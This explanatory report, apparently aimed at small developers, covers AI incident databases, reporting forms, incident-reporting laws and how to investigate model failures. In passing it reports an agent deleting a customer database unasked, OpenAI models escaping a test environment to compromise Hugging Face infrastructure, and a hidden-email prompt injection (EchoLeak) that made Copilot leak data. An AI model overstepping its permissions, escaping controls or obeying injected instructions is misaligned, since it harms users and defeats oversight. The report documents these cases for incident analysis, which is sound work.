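The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies labels like these to the whole AI Incident Database but does not collect incidents of its own. It uses language models to classify each incident, based on the stored reports, by the severity of ten kinds of harm, the risk level under the EU AI Act, the cause, the general domain of risk and a more specific subdomain. Policymakers can then look for trends without having to read all of the database's more than 1,000 records.

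MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of whether language models classify incidents as consistently as people do. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents from the reports on them, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer for each rating. Eight models classified the same incidents with the same instructions, and the researchers compared the results with the agreed answers.

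For severity and legal risk, where the categories have an order, the main measure was quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

The weight of each disagreement is the square of the difference between the two ratings. If one rater chooses 2 and the other 3, the weight is 1, and if they choose 1 and 4, it is 9. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

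The two reviewers often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.31 for severity, conventionally rated "fair", and 0.56 for the EU risk level, rated "moderate". Several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on severity, cause and domain without any changes to the instructions. The leading models fell just short on subdomain, but the difference is too small to matter with ten incidents. The models did worst on the EU risk level, where four of the eight scored below zero.

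The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions on EU risk. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every measure. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

This is encouraging for a cheap way to sort large numbers of reports, but the test was small and the last result is probably too favourable. The researchers developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents they used to test them, though they plan to set some incidents aside for later checks. With only ten incidents, one changed answer shifts the exact-match rate by ten percentage points on measures with one rating per incident. The human benchmark is also rather easy to match, because it compares two people's first attempts,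 while the models' score compares one attempt with an answer that both people had already discussed.

More importantly for small developers, the reviewers and the models had to rely on the stored reports alone. A model could match all the experts' labels and still repeat every error and omission in the press coverage. Better classification would not add Railway's explanation to the PocketOS record, or add an incident that nobody had reported.

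### What the reporting forms ask

A developer who wants to report a failure directly will find a variety of forms. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems, mostly as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026, before building their own shared form. The twelve included forms from model providers, security agencies and the four databases described above.

Three of the twelve let reporters stay anonymous: the AI Incident Database, Anthropic's form for security vulnerabilities and the form of the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software companies handle vulnerabilities. Nine have a way to publish reports, and eight have a process for sharing them with other organisations. The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and AVID are not among those eight, so the model provider may not hear about a report that a developer submits to one of them.

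The total number of fields ranges from seven, on OpenAI's form for security researchers, to 53, on the form of MITRE ATLAS, a project that collects attacks on AI systems.

| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | 4 | 7 | No |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | No |
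| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |

A shorter incident report form can collect more kinds of information than a longer one. Longpre and colleagues listed the kinds of information a report might contain, such as the date, severity and steps to reproduce the problem. MITRE's 53 fields cover 19 of these kinds, while the OECD's 29 fields cover 21.

Nearly all the forms record the model poorly. As the first section explained, most have no separate fields for its version or the access route. The booking company could accurately answer "Claude" or "GPT", but the provider would still not know which model snapshot produced the false refund or whether the request came through the API, a kit or a consumer app. Only two forms, CERT's and Google's, include a question about whether the reporter has already made the problem public.

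The false refund would not fit most of these forms. Four belong to model providers and cover only the provider's own systems, and three of those four are for security vulnerabilities. CERT and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also deal with security, and MITRE ATLAS concentrates on deliberate attacks. The OECD's form is a framework that some governments use among themselves and is not open to the public. The founders would do best to report to the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC if a customer had lost money, and to AVID if nobody had. But they might not find any of these databases. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about the existing channels, and a company that sells booking software is even less likely to know about them.

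### A test against compulsory reports

Researchers need a more complete list of incidents to find out what a database misses. California has such a list for self-driving cars, because companies that test them on public roads must report every collision within ten days. The companies must also report each year how far their cars have driven.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the state's list with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

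The researchers also used each series to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion" of a risk. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with about 9.7% expected by chance. A regulator with only the database could not have worked out when collisions were rising.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database because the state's list must include minor bumps that may not have caused any harm worth recording. The database's series also appears to include some crashes outside California and some involving Tesla's supervised driving software, which the state's list would not cover. Even so, journalists follow self-driving cars closely, and crashes happen in public. Errors in a small company's chatbot attract far less attention, so the databases probably miss a larger share of them, although nobody has measured this.

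Abraham and colleagues learned more from reading the database than from counting its entries. They could tell from the reports that Waymo's earliest recorded incident in California was in 2016, that its competitor Cruise had deployed there by 2022, and that Cruise withdrew in 2023. A small developer can also read the database to learn how a failure happened to somebody else, even if the number of similar entries means little.

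### Which small-developer failures get recorded

No study has compared an incident database with the private logs of small developers, so the judgments in this table combine evidence about the databases with inference about failures that never reach them.

| Type of failure | Likely coverage | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic loss | Good, if it becomes news | PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both have records | Similar losses at firms without an audience are mostly missing |
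| Wrong answers to customers | Poor | Customer service is a small part of the chatbot incidents | Most cases end as a private complaint or refund |
| Gradual decline after a model update | Poor | Paeth and colleagues find that harms without a clear start or end are hard to record | Few small developers can show that a decline occurred |
| Near miss | Poor | The AI Incident Database accepts some, but needs a source | Firms rarely publish an account of harm that did not happen |
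| One fault across many applications | Very poor | Sources often lack the technical details needed to link events | Each developer's case looks too minor to report |
| Failure outside English-language news | Uneven | Atherton found many missed incidents by searching local media | Searches for fake videos will not uncover many software failures |

The evidence is strongest for dramatic losses because public records of them exist, but publicity makes a difference even among these. Crane's post had millions of views, whereas the Railway customer who lost a database eleven days earlier left only a support thread that did not mention AI.

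The mix of recent incidents is the best evidence of how well the databases capture wrong answers to customers. From February to April, the editors put nine incidents in a category for chatbots and AI companions, which covered self-harm, delusions, emotional dependence, dangerous advice and customer support failures. The 11 incidents in the equivalent category for May to July concerned violence, self-harm, delusions, dangerous advice and content unsuitable for children. Customer losses probably rarely appear because a customer who loses €600 complains to the company and no journalist hears of it, though it is also possible that small companies' chatbots seldom cause losses.

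Gradual declines are hard to record as incidents because a record needs a date and a decline often has no obvious one. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families. It is unclear when the faulty parts came into use or when the harm ended. The case still entered the database because the harm was enormous and the government resigned over it. If a chatbot's answers get slightly worse after a model update, the developer may notice only that more customers are asking to speak to a person. None of the seven agent and workflow failures recorded from February to April was a decline of this kind, although users complained about the quality of Claude Code during part of that period.

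The databases contain near misses. In February 2026, a dialysis patient reportedly came close to receiving potentially inappropriate fluids because of an AI system's sepsis alert, but a clinician intervened. The AI Incident Database's spring roundup includes this case because somebody reported it. Software companies seldom report near misses, as Nash's collection of incident reports showed.

Faults that affect many applications are the hardest to record. The AI Incident Database can handle many victims when one company is responsible, as it did when Discord's moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 people by mistake. But when a thousand small developers share a model, an editor would need a source for each case and some proof that the cases had the same cause. Paeth and colleagues report that even the accidents they receive involving the same model of car often lack the technical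 details needed to tell them apart. The reporting forms add to the problem because they have no field for the model's version.

Language affects the databases differently. The OECD's monitor takes in news from many countries, and one of its newest items in November was about a fake photograph in a political dispute in Galicia, Spain. The AI Incident Database depends more on where its editors look. Besides the work on Kosovo, they spent early 2026 searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe, and found scams dating back to 2023. Fact-checkers there collect fake videos because exposing them is their job. No equivalent group looks for the mistakes of a small Croatian company whose booking chatbot misleads a customer, and a search in Croatian will not find them unless the company or the customer publishes something.

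## Which laws make a small developer report, and to whom?

California has a fuller list of self-driving collisions than the AI Incident Database because the state requires companies to report them. No law requires such reports for most of the software small developers build. The EU's AI Act requires incident reports about certain high-risk uses of AI, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at companies that train the largest models. A small developer is more likely to have to report an incident under older laws on personal data and security, which apply whether or not the software uses AI.

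### How a small developer becomes the provider of a high-risk system

Duties under the AI Act depend mainly on what a system is for. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, record logs and register the system, while providers of ordinary chatbots mainly have to make clear to users that they are not talking to a person. Providers of most other systems have no duties under the Act. While preparing its proposal, the Commission estimated that these systems would make up 85% of the total.

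The booking company is both provider and deployer of its support chatbot, but neither role obliges it to report incidents while the chatbot only answers customers' questions. That would change if the founders added a tool that ranks applicants for teaching jobs at the studios. Recruitment is in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company would become the provider of a high-risk system and each studio would become a deployer. The company would have this role even though it has only three employees and another firm trained the model.

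A company can also become the provider of a system that somebody else built. Under Article 25 of the Act, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If a studio gives the support chatbot CVs and tells it to pick the best teacher, the studio becomes the provider for that use. The booking company then has to help with documentation and technical information, unless it had clearly stated, for example in its terms of service, that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

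Rewriting the chatbot's instructions or adding help articles would not change the company's role. Training the model further on old support conversations would not normally make the company responsible for the model itself. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this exemption does not cover high-risk systems.

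### What Article 73 requires

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) in the country where the incident happened. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets deadlines that depend on the harm.

| Harm | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
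| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident, or probably did, and it may send an incomplete report first. The deadlines are counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so the period could start before the founders know about it.

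Suppose a yoga studio notices on 1 March 2028 that the ranking tool rejects candidates by ethnicity. The studio must tell the booking company immediately, which means within 24 hours under the European Commission's draft guidance. The company's three founders then have until 16 March at the latest to report the problem. If they do not answer the studio within 24 hours, perhaps because they are on holiday, their duties pass to the studio under the draft. The studio could then be responsible for an investigation that it has no means to carry out.

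The founders must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. They would probably want to rewrite the tool's instructions at once, since software teams often undo a recent change first and look for the cause later. But under Article 73, the provider must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The alterations the draft lists include software updates, configuration changes and edited log files. It would be safer for the founders to switch the tool off, save its logs and instructions, and notify the authority before changing anything.

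Even this case might not be reportable. The draft limits reportable breaches of fundamental rights to those that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale", because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. A tool with five client studios could reject dozens of applicants without clearly meeting that test. A small provider may therefore have less to report because it has few customers.

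Some high-risk systems already come under other reporting rules. For medical devices and much of finance and critical infrastructure, Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. A small company whose AI device injures a patient would report the injury under medical device law instead.

### When the EU duty starts

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given by artificialintelligenceact.eu and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. In July 2026, however, the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Under the amended *Article 113*, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement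 does not mention Article 73, which is in a different chapter.

The provider of a recruitment tool almost certainly does not have to report incidents yet, because a duty on providers of high-risk systems has little practical meaning before the classification rules apply. A transition rule in the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), supports this reading. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules begin, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* likewise places the high-risk rules in December 2027 and August 2028, and gives no separate date for incident reports. Some doubt remains because the amending law does not postpone Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, by name.

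The guidance is unfinished too. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published drafts of the guidance and a reporting template on 26 September that year and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The final guidance had still not appeared in summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The 24-hour rule for deployers and the "large scale" test could both change before anyone has to follow them.

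### Duties on companies that train the largest models

A separate part of the AI Act, already in force, covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. The company that supplies the booking chatbot's model may well have this duty, but the booking company does not.

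The US state laws also depend on who trained the model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A single chip performing 400 trillion operations a second would need about 8,000 years to do that. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty applies whatever the developer's revenue, but other duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

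New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the payments news site The Paypers. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

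Small developers fall outside all three laws because they have not trained a frontier model, and most of their failures would also be far too minor to qualify. In California, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Members of the public can also report these incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so a small developer could use that channel for such an event, but not for a false refund.

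Even at the largest developers, a serious incident can fall below a state's reporting threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be.

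The EU's AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article said that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a later incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. GovAI, a research organisation, wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, and it also wants a trial of safe harbours. These changes would increase the kinds of events that frontier developers report, but would not extend reporting to the companies that build on their models.

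### The federal process in the United States

In September 2026, Merken and Scarcella found no federal law that generally required AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. In October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for labs to report to federal officials. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these steps as a move towards a shared record of AI failures.

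The next day, the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. The practices use the term "super intelligence control incident" for cases where an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby undermines the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An event can count even if it harms no outsiders, but not if an attacker's instructions were the main cause. The agencies also want to hear about near misses, and ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse the causes before a system resumes operation.

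The PocketOS deletion resembles a control incident, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything and no attacker was involved. It is less clear that the agent compromised a limit, since Railway's API accepted the token for any operation and the main restrictions were written instructions. In any case, the practices are for organisations that train and test advanced agents. PocketOS was a customer using one in ordinary work, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the agencies expect reports from such companies.

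Hoefer also describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most legal deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a two-month delay in noticing can be lawful. A small developer without monitoring may never become aware of an incident, so these deadlines may never start.

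### Older laws that can still require a report

The most important reporting law for a small developer is probably the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data. The company that decides why and how the data is used must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A company that only handles data on a customer's behalf must tell that customer without undue delay.

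If the booking company's chatbot showed one studio's client list to another, the founders would have to tell the studio whose list was exposed, which would then have to consider notifying the authority. Merken and Scarcella explain that all 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain types of personal information. The types vary by state, so these laws might not cover the client list. They also apply only to exposure, whereas the GDPR covers loss too, so an agent that deletes the only copy of a customer database could cause a notifiable breach in the EU but not in the United States.

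Reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026, a date set out in Prighter's *Chapter 8 (Art. 66 - 71)*. Makers of software products must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. Small makers have the same duty, although authorities cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline. The Act would normally cover a downloadable coding tool, but it often would not cover a service that runs entirely on a website.

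Other rules affect small developers mainly through their customers. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires larger companies in important sectors to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. EU financial firms must report major technology failures under a separate law, and US public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide it matters to investors. A bank with such a deadline is likely to require a small supplier, by contract, to report incidents to it sooner.

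Consumer law rarely requires an incident report, but it can make a company pay for a chatbot's mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement fare refund. The yoga studio's owner is a business customer, so a claim for the €600 might depend on contract law instead. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about the safety of its AI. A public post-incident report that hid a known weakness could add to the company's legal trouble.

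### PocketOS and the false refund under each law

The table applies each set of rules to the two failures, assuming that PocketOS and the booking company are small private companies and that nobody was physically hurt.

| Law or process | PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | Booking chatbot's false refund |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No report. Car rental bookings are not a high-risk use | No report. Customer support is not a high-risk use |
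| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No duty on PocketOS, and probably too minor for Anthropic to report | No duty on the company, and far too minor for the model provider to report |
| California SB 53 | No report. PocketOS trained no frontier model | No report, for the same reason |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | No report. Neither was in force, and PocketOS trained no frontier model | No report, even after 1 January 2027 |
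| White House process and federal practices | Neither existed yet, and both focus on AI developers | No report |
| GDPR, if it applies | PocketOS would have to tell the rental firms, which might have to notify an authority | No report, unless the reply disclosed personal data |
| US state breach laws | Probably no report. The agent deleted the data but did not expose it | No report |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No report. The duty started in September | No report. This was not a security incident |
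| Consumer and contract law | No report, but rental firms might claim for their losses | No report, but the owner might claim the €600 |

The GDPR is the only law in the table that might have required PocketOS to report the deletion. European data protection authorities treat even a temporary loss of access to personal data as a breach, so Railway's recovery of the database would not have removed any duty to report. The notification would have covered the people affected, the likely consequences and the company's response. But it would not have had to mention that an AI agent made the request or which model the agent used, so an adequate notice could have contained nothing that would help another company using Cursor.

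### Should small developers have to report?

The main argument for sparing small firms is cost. The European Parliament and Council write in the amending law that most EU companies are small or medium-sized and that the Act's burdens should be proportionate. They weakened the requirement to train staff in AI, partly because it fell heavily on smaller enterprises, and simplified documentation and quality management for small companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's list of concessions does not include incident reporting, so a small provider of a high-risk system will still have to meet the usual reporting deadlines.

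Another objection is the volume of reports. In the earlier example, one model fault produced false policies at 180 small companies in a month. If each company spent three hours on a report, together they would spend 540 hours reporting the same fault. Those reports could reveal the common problem, but only if each report included the model snapshot and somebody compared them. An authority without the staff to do this would just have 180 separate reports of minor losses.

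In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York monitors too narrow a group. They mainly object to rules that identify dangerous systems by the money and computing power used to train them, because an agent can do damage with a smaller model if it has enough autonomy and access to tools. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running on local computers, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. They also point out that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded ones were for unconstrained environments.

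Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the gap worse. The company that trained such a model can't see what the model does on someone else's server, so a law that relies on that company to report will miss incidents there. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain, with criteria based on autonomy, tool use and the setting in which a system runs. They also want standards for incident reports and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

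This is a good argument for collecting information from small developers, but a weaker one for making all of them report every failure. Under the criteria, the PocketOS agent would be a strong candidate for a reporting duty because it acted on its own with a powerful token, but the refund chatbot would not, because it can only answer questions. A narrower law could require companies of any size to file a short report when an agent deletes data, moves money or changes access rights without authorisation, and leave false answers to voluntary reporting.

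Even a narrow reporting duty would depend on people recognising the events it covers. US hospitals have compliance staff and long experience of reporting, yet the inspector general found that they missed most of the events they were legally required to report. A three-person software company would probably need a much simpler rule to do better.

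## What can a small developer find out about why the model misbehaved?

A small developer can usually establish what its software sent to the model, what the model returned and what the software did next, if it saved those records. It can rarely establish why the model produced that output, because the model provider has some of the evidence it would need and some of that evidence does not exist.

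### Who has which records

The booking company's founders can save every question, retrieved article and reply that passes through their code, along with their own instructions, any tool calls and the tools' permissions, as long as they start before anything goes wrong.

Developers should also save the request identifier, a unique code that the provider's support staff can use to find a specific request. Anthropic attaches one to every API response. OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends logging these codes and says customers can add their own to each request. If a connection fails and no response arrives, OpenAI can use the customer's code to check whether it received the request.

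An application vendor's software may change a request before sending it to the model provider. The booking company's kit might add instructions, shorten long documents or switch to a default model. The founders' log shows what they gave the kit, which may differ from what the kit sent to the provider. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor's software, so a complete record of the deletion would have to include Cursor's logs too.

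Only the provider knows how it trained the model, what it has changed on its servers and which safety filters ran on a request. A developer that buys the model through a cloud platform may have another firm to ask. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, for example, Amazon processes the data when customers use Claude through its Bedrock service.

### What a model name guarantees

A model snapshot is a fixed version of a model, and a developer who names one in each request knows which version produced a reply. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that each Claude model ID refers to one snapshot, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) never change. IDs since the Claude 4.6 generation contain no date, and Anthropic says it is a common misconception that they point to the newest version. Some older Claude models do have short names that point to the latest snapshot.

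Other providers also offer names whose underlying model can change. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI switched "chat-latest" to a new snapshot and promised regular updates, according to its *Changelog*. Google emails customers two weeks before it changes the model behind one of its "latest" names. A founder who misses the email could spend days looking for a fault in their own code. Google's "stable" names are safer, although it promises only that stable models "usually don't change".

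A model's behaviour can change even when the developer uses a fixed snapshot. Anthropic can change the router that sends requests to servers, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which selects each piece of text from the model's probabilities. It tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a stable model ID starts to behave differently. It does not list the dates of these updates in the same place, so a developer cannot easily compare them with a rise in complaints. If two developers report the same fault in the same snapshot, an analyst has good reason to compare the cases but cannot assume they have the same cause.

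### How long the evidence lasts

Providers delete most API conversations within weeks. The table is based on OpenAI's guide to data controls, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* and *Data logging and sharing*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own copy of prompts and replies | Usually up to 30 days | Usually up to 30 days | 55 days |
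| Copy for the customer | At least 30 days by default in the Responses API | Transcripts of Claude Managed Agents, until the customer deletes them | Up to 55 days; on by default for paid projects created since 26 October 2026 |
| Longer storage | If the law requires it, or to prevent harm | Up to 2 years for flagged content; 5 years for feedback and bug reports | Logs that the customer saves in a dataset |

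Suppose the chatbot makes its false promise on 1 March, and the yoga studio's owner complains on 10 April that no refund has arrived. A 30-day log would no longer contain the conversation. A 55-day log would keep it until 25 April, leaving the founders about two weeks to retrieve it.

The provider's copy of the conversation may not help the developer, even if it still exists. OpenAI and Google keep these logs to detect abuse, and a false refund promise normally breaks no usage policy, so nothing would mark the conversation for longer storage. Anthropic states in one place that it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, and in another that it keeps no conversation content by default, except for certain models. A developer should not count on Anthropic having a copy.

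OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers apply for zero data retention, under which the provider generally does not store prompts and replies. Anthropic does not normally offer it for its Fable and Mythos models, which require 30 days of storage. Zero retention may be a sensible choice for a company that handles medical records, but it makes the company's own log the only record of most failures.

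A provider can also retire a model, after which an outside developer cannot rerun a failed request on it. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification needed*, quotes a notice that OpenAI will shut down API access to four GPT-5 snapshots on 10 December 2026. The developer was using one of them, from August 2025, in a live product. At Google, a request to a retired model typically returns an error.

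### Three groups of causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, presents a framework for investigating such failures, adapted from methods for studying human error in fields such as aviation. The framework treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes and identifies the records that could confirm or rule out each kind of cause.

| Group | What it covers | Most useful records |
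|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, scaffolding | System prompt, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | User's request, retrieved text, tool versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | Reasoning text, replies and actions |

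The booking company's page of instructions is a system prompt, the standing instructions that go with every conversation. Scaffolding is the code around the model that assembles its input and runs its tools. The provider controls the training, but a small developer writes the system prompt and may write the scaffolding, so the founders can investigate some system factors themselves.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" for observable faults in what an agent does, without implying that it thinks like a person. They concede that the science behind this part of the framework is young. The reasoning text that some models generate before they act can help identify these faults, but it does not always match the process that produced the action. An explanation the agent generates afterwards, like the one Crane published, is even weaker evidence.

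Even in a well-known case, outsiders may be unable to tell why a model misbehaved. In 2025, security researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a user's private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the malicious email, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request or had distinguished them and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the activity logs and reasoning text.

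### Sixteen cancelled classes

Suppose the booking company also offers an agent that can change a studio's timetable. A studio owner writes, "Please cancel Thursday's 7 pm class, the boiler is broken." The agent cancels the class on that Thursday and the next fifteen, and the calendar service emails 90 students.

The founders start with the tool call. The calendar's cancel operation has an optional "scope" setting, which can be "single" or "series". The agent's request left it out, and the calendar cancels the whole series when the setting is missing. The calendar's instructions explain this default, but the scaffolding log shows that the kit had removed the explanation when it shortened the instructions to save money.

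The founders now have several contributing factors:

- The calendar has a risky default, and the agent had permission to cancel sixteen classes without approval (contextual factors).
- The kit removed a necessary instruction, and the founders' system prompt did not require confirmation for large changes (system factors).
- The agent sent an incomplete request (a cognitive error in carrying out the action).

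The scaffolding log showed that the model never received the sentence from the calendar's instructions. Without the log, the founders might have concluded that the model had ignored the instructions, and added a stern reminder to read them. If the log had shown the full instructions, the same request would have pointed to a failure of observation or understanding, and the kit's vendor would have had nothing to repair.

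Some categories overlap. The missing sentence is a scaffolding fault, but it also left the agent with incomplete information, which is a contextual factor. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise investigators to choose the category that best helps them find a fix.

The founders can fix all of these faults except the model's tendency to leave out an optional setting. They do not know whether its training encouraged this, or whether another snapshot would do the same. But they can measure how often it happens by running the saved request many times against a copy of the calendar.

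### What "could not reproduce" means

In the company's logs, the agent had received 200 similar requests with the same shortened instructions and had left out the scope once, an observed failure rate of 1 in 200. With only one failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36. The calculations below use 1 in 200 as the assumed true rate.

If each run is independent and fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is:

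chance of seeing a failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.005, the founders can solve for the number of runs that gives a 95% chance:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.995) ≈ 597.6

They therefore need 598 runs. The table also gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, if every run succeeds.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-200 failure | Highest plausible rate if no run fails |
|---|---|---|
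| 20 | 10% | 1 in 7 |
| 100 | 39% | 1 in 34 |
| 300 | 78% | 1 in 101 |
| 598 | 95% | 1 in 200 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 334 |

Even if the fault is still there, a founder who tries the request 20 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Even 300 successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of almost 1%, twice the rate the founders are looking for. Dividing three by the number of successful runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. A report that says "could not reproduce" is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the number of attempts.

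Cost can limit the number of attempts. Making 598 runs costs about $12 if each is a two-cent chatbot reply, but about $1,200 if each is a long coding session that costs $2. Somebody also has to restore the files and databases before each coding session.

The choice of input can matter more than the number of runs. Suppose 1% of customers phrase a question in a way that makes the chatbot fail half the time, and it never fails otherwise. The overall failure rate would be 1 in 200. A developer who tests a different wording could run it thousands of times without a failure, while five runs of a failing customer's exact words would have a 97% chance of producing at least one. To rerun the customer's input, the developer needs the whole saved request, including the earlier conversation and any retrieved articles.

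Repeated runs may also not be independent. Anthropic's routing error in 2025, for example, affected only some requests. If a developer's tests all go to unaffected servers, running more of them will not reveal such a fault.

The provider may also have fixed the fault before the developer starts testing. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice that a bug had degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September. A developer who changed their instructions on 5 September and then saw no more failures could easily have credited the new instructions. Once the notice appeared, a developer with dated logs could have checked whether the bad replies fell within that period.

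### What "fixed" means

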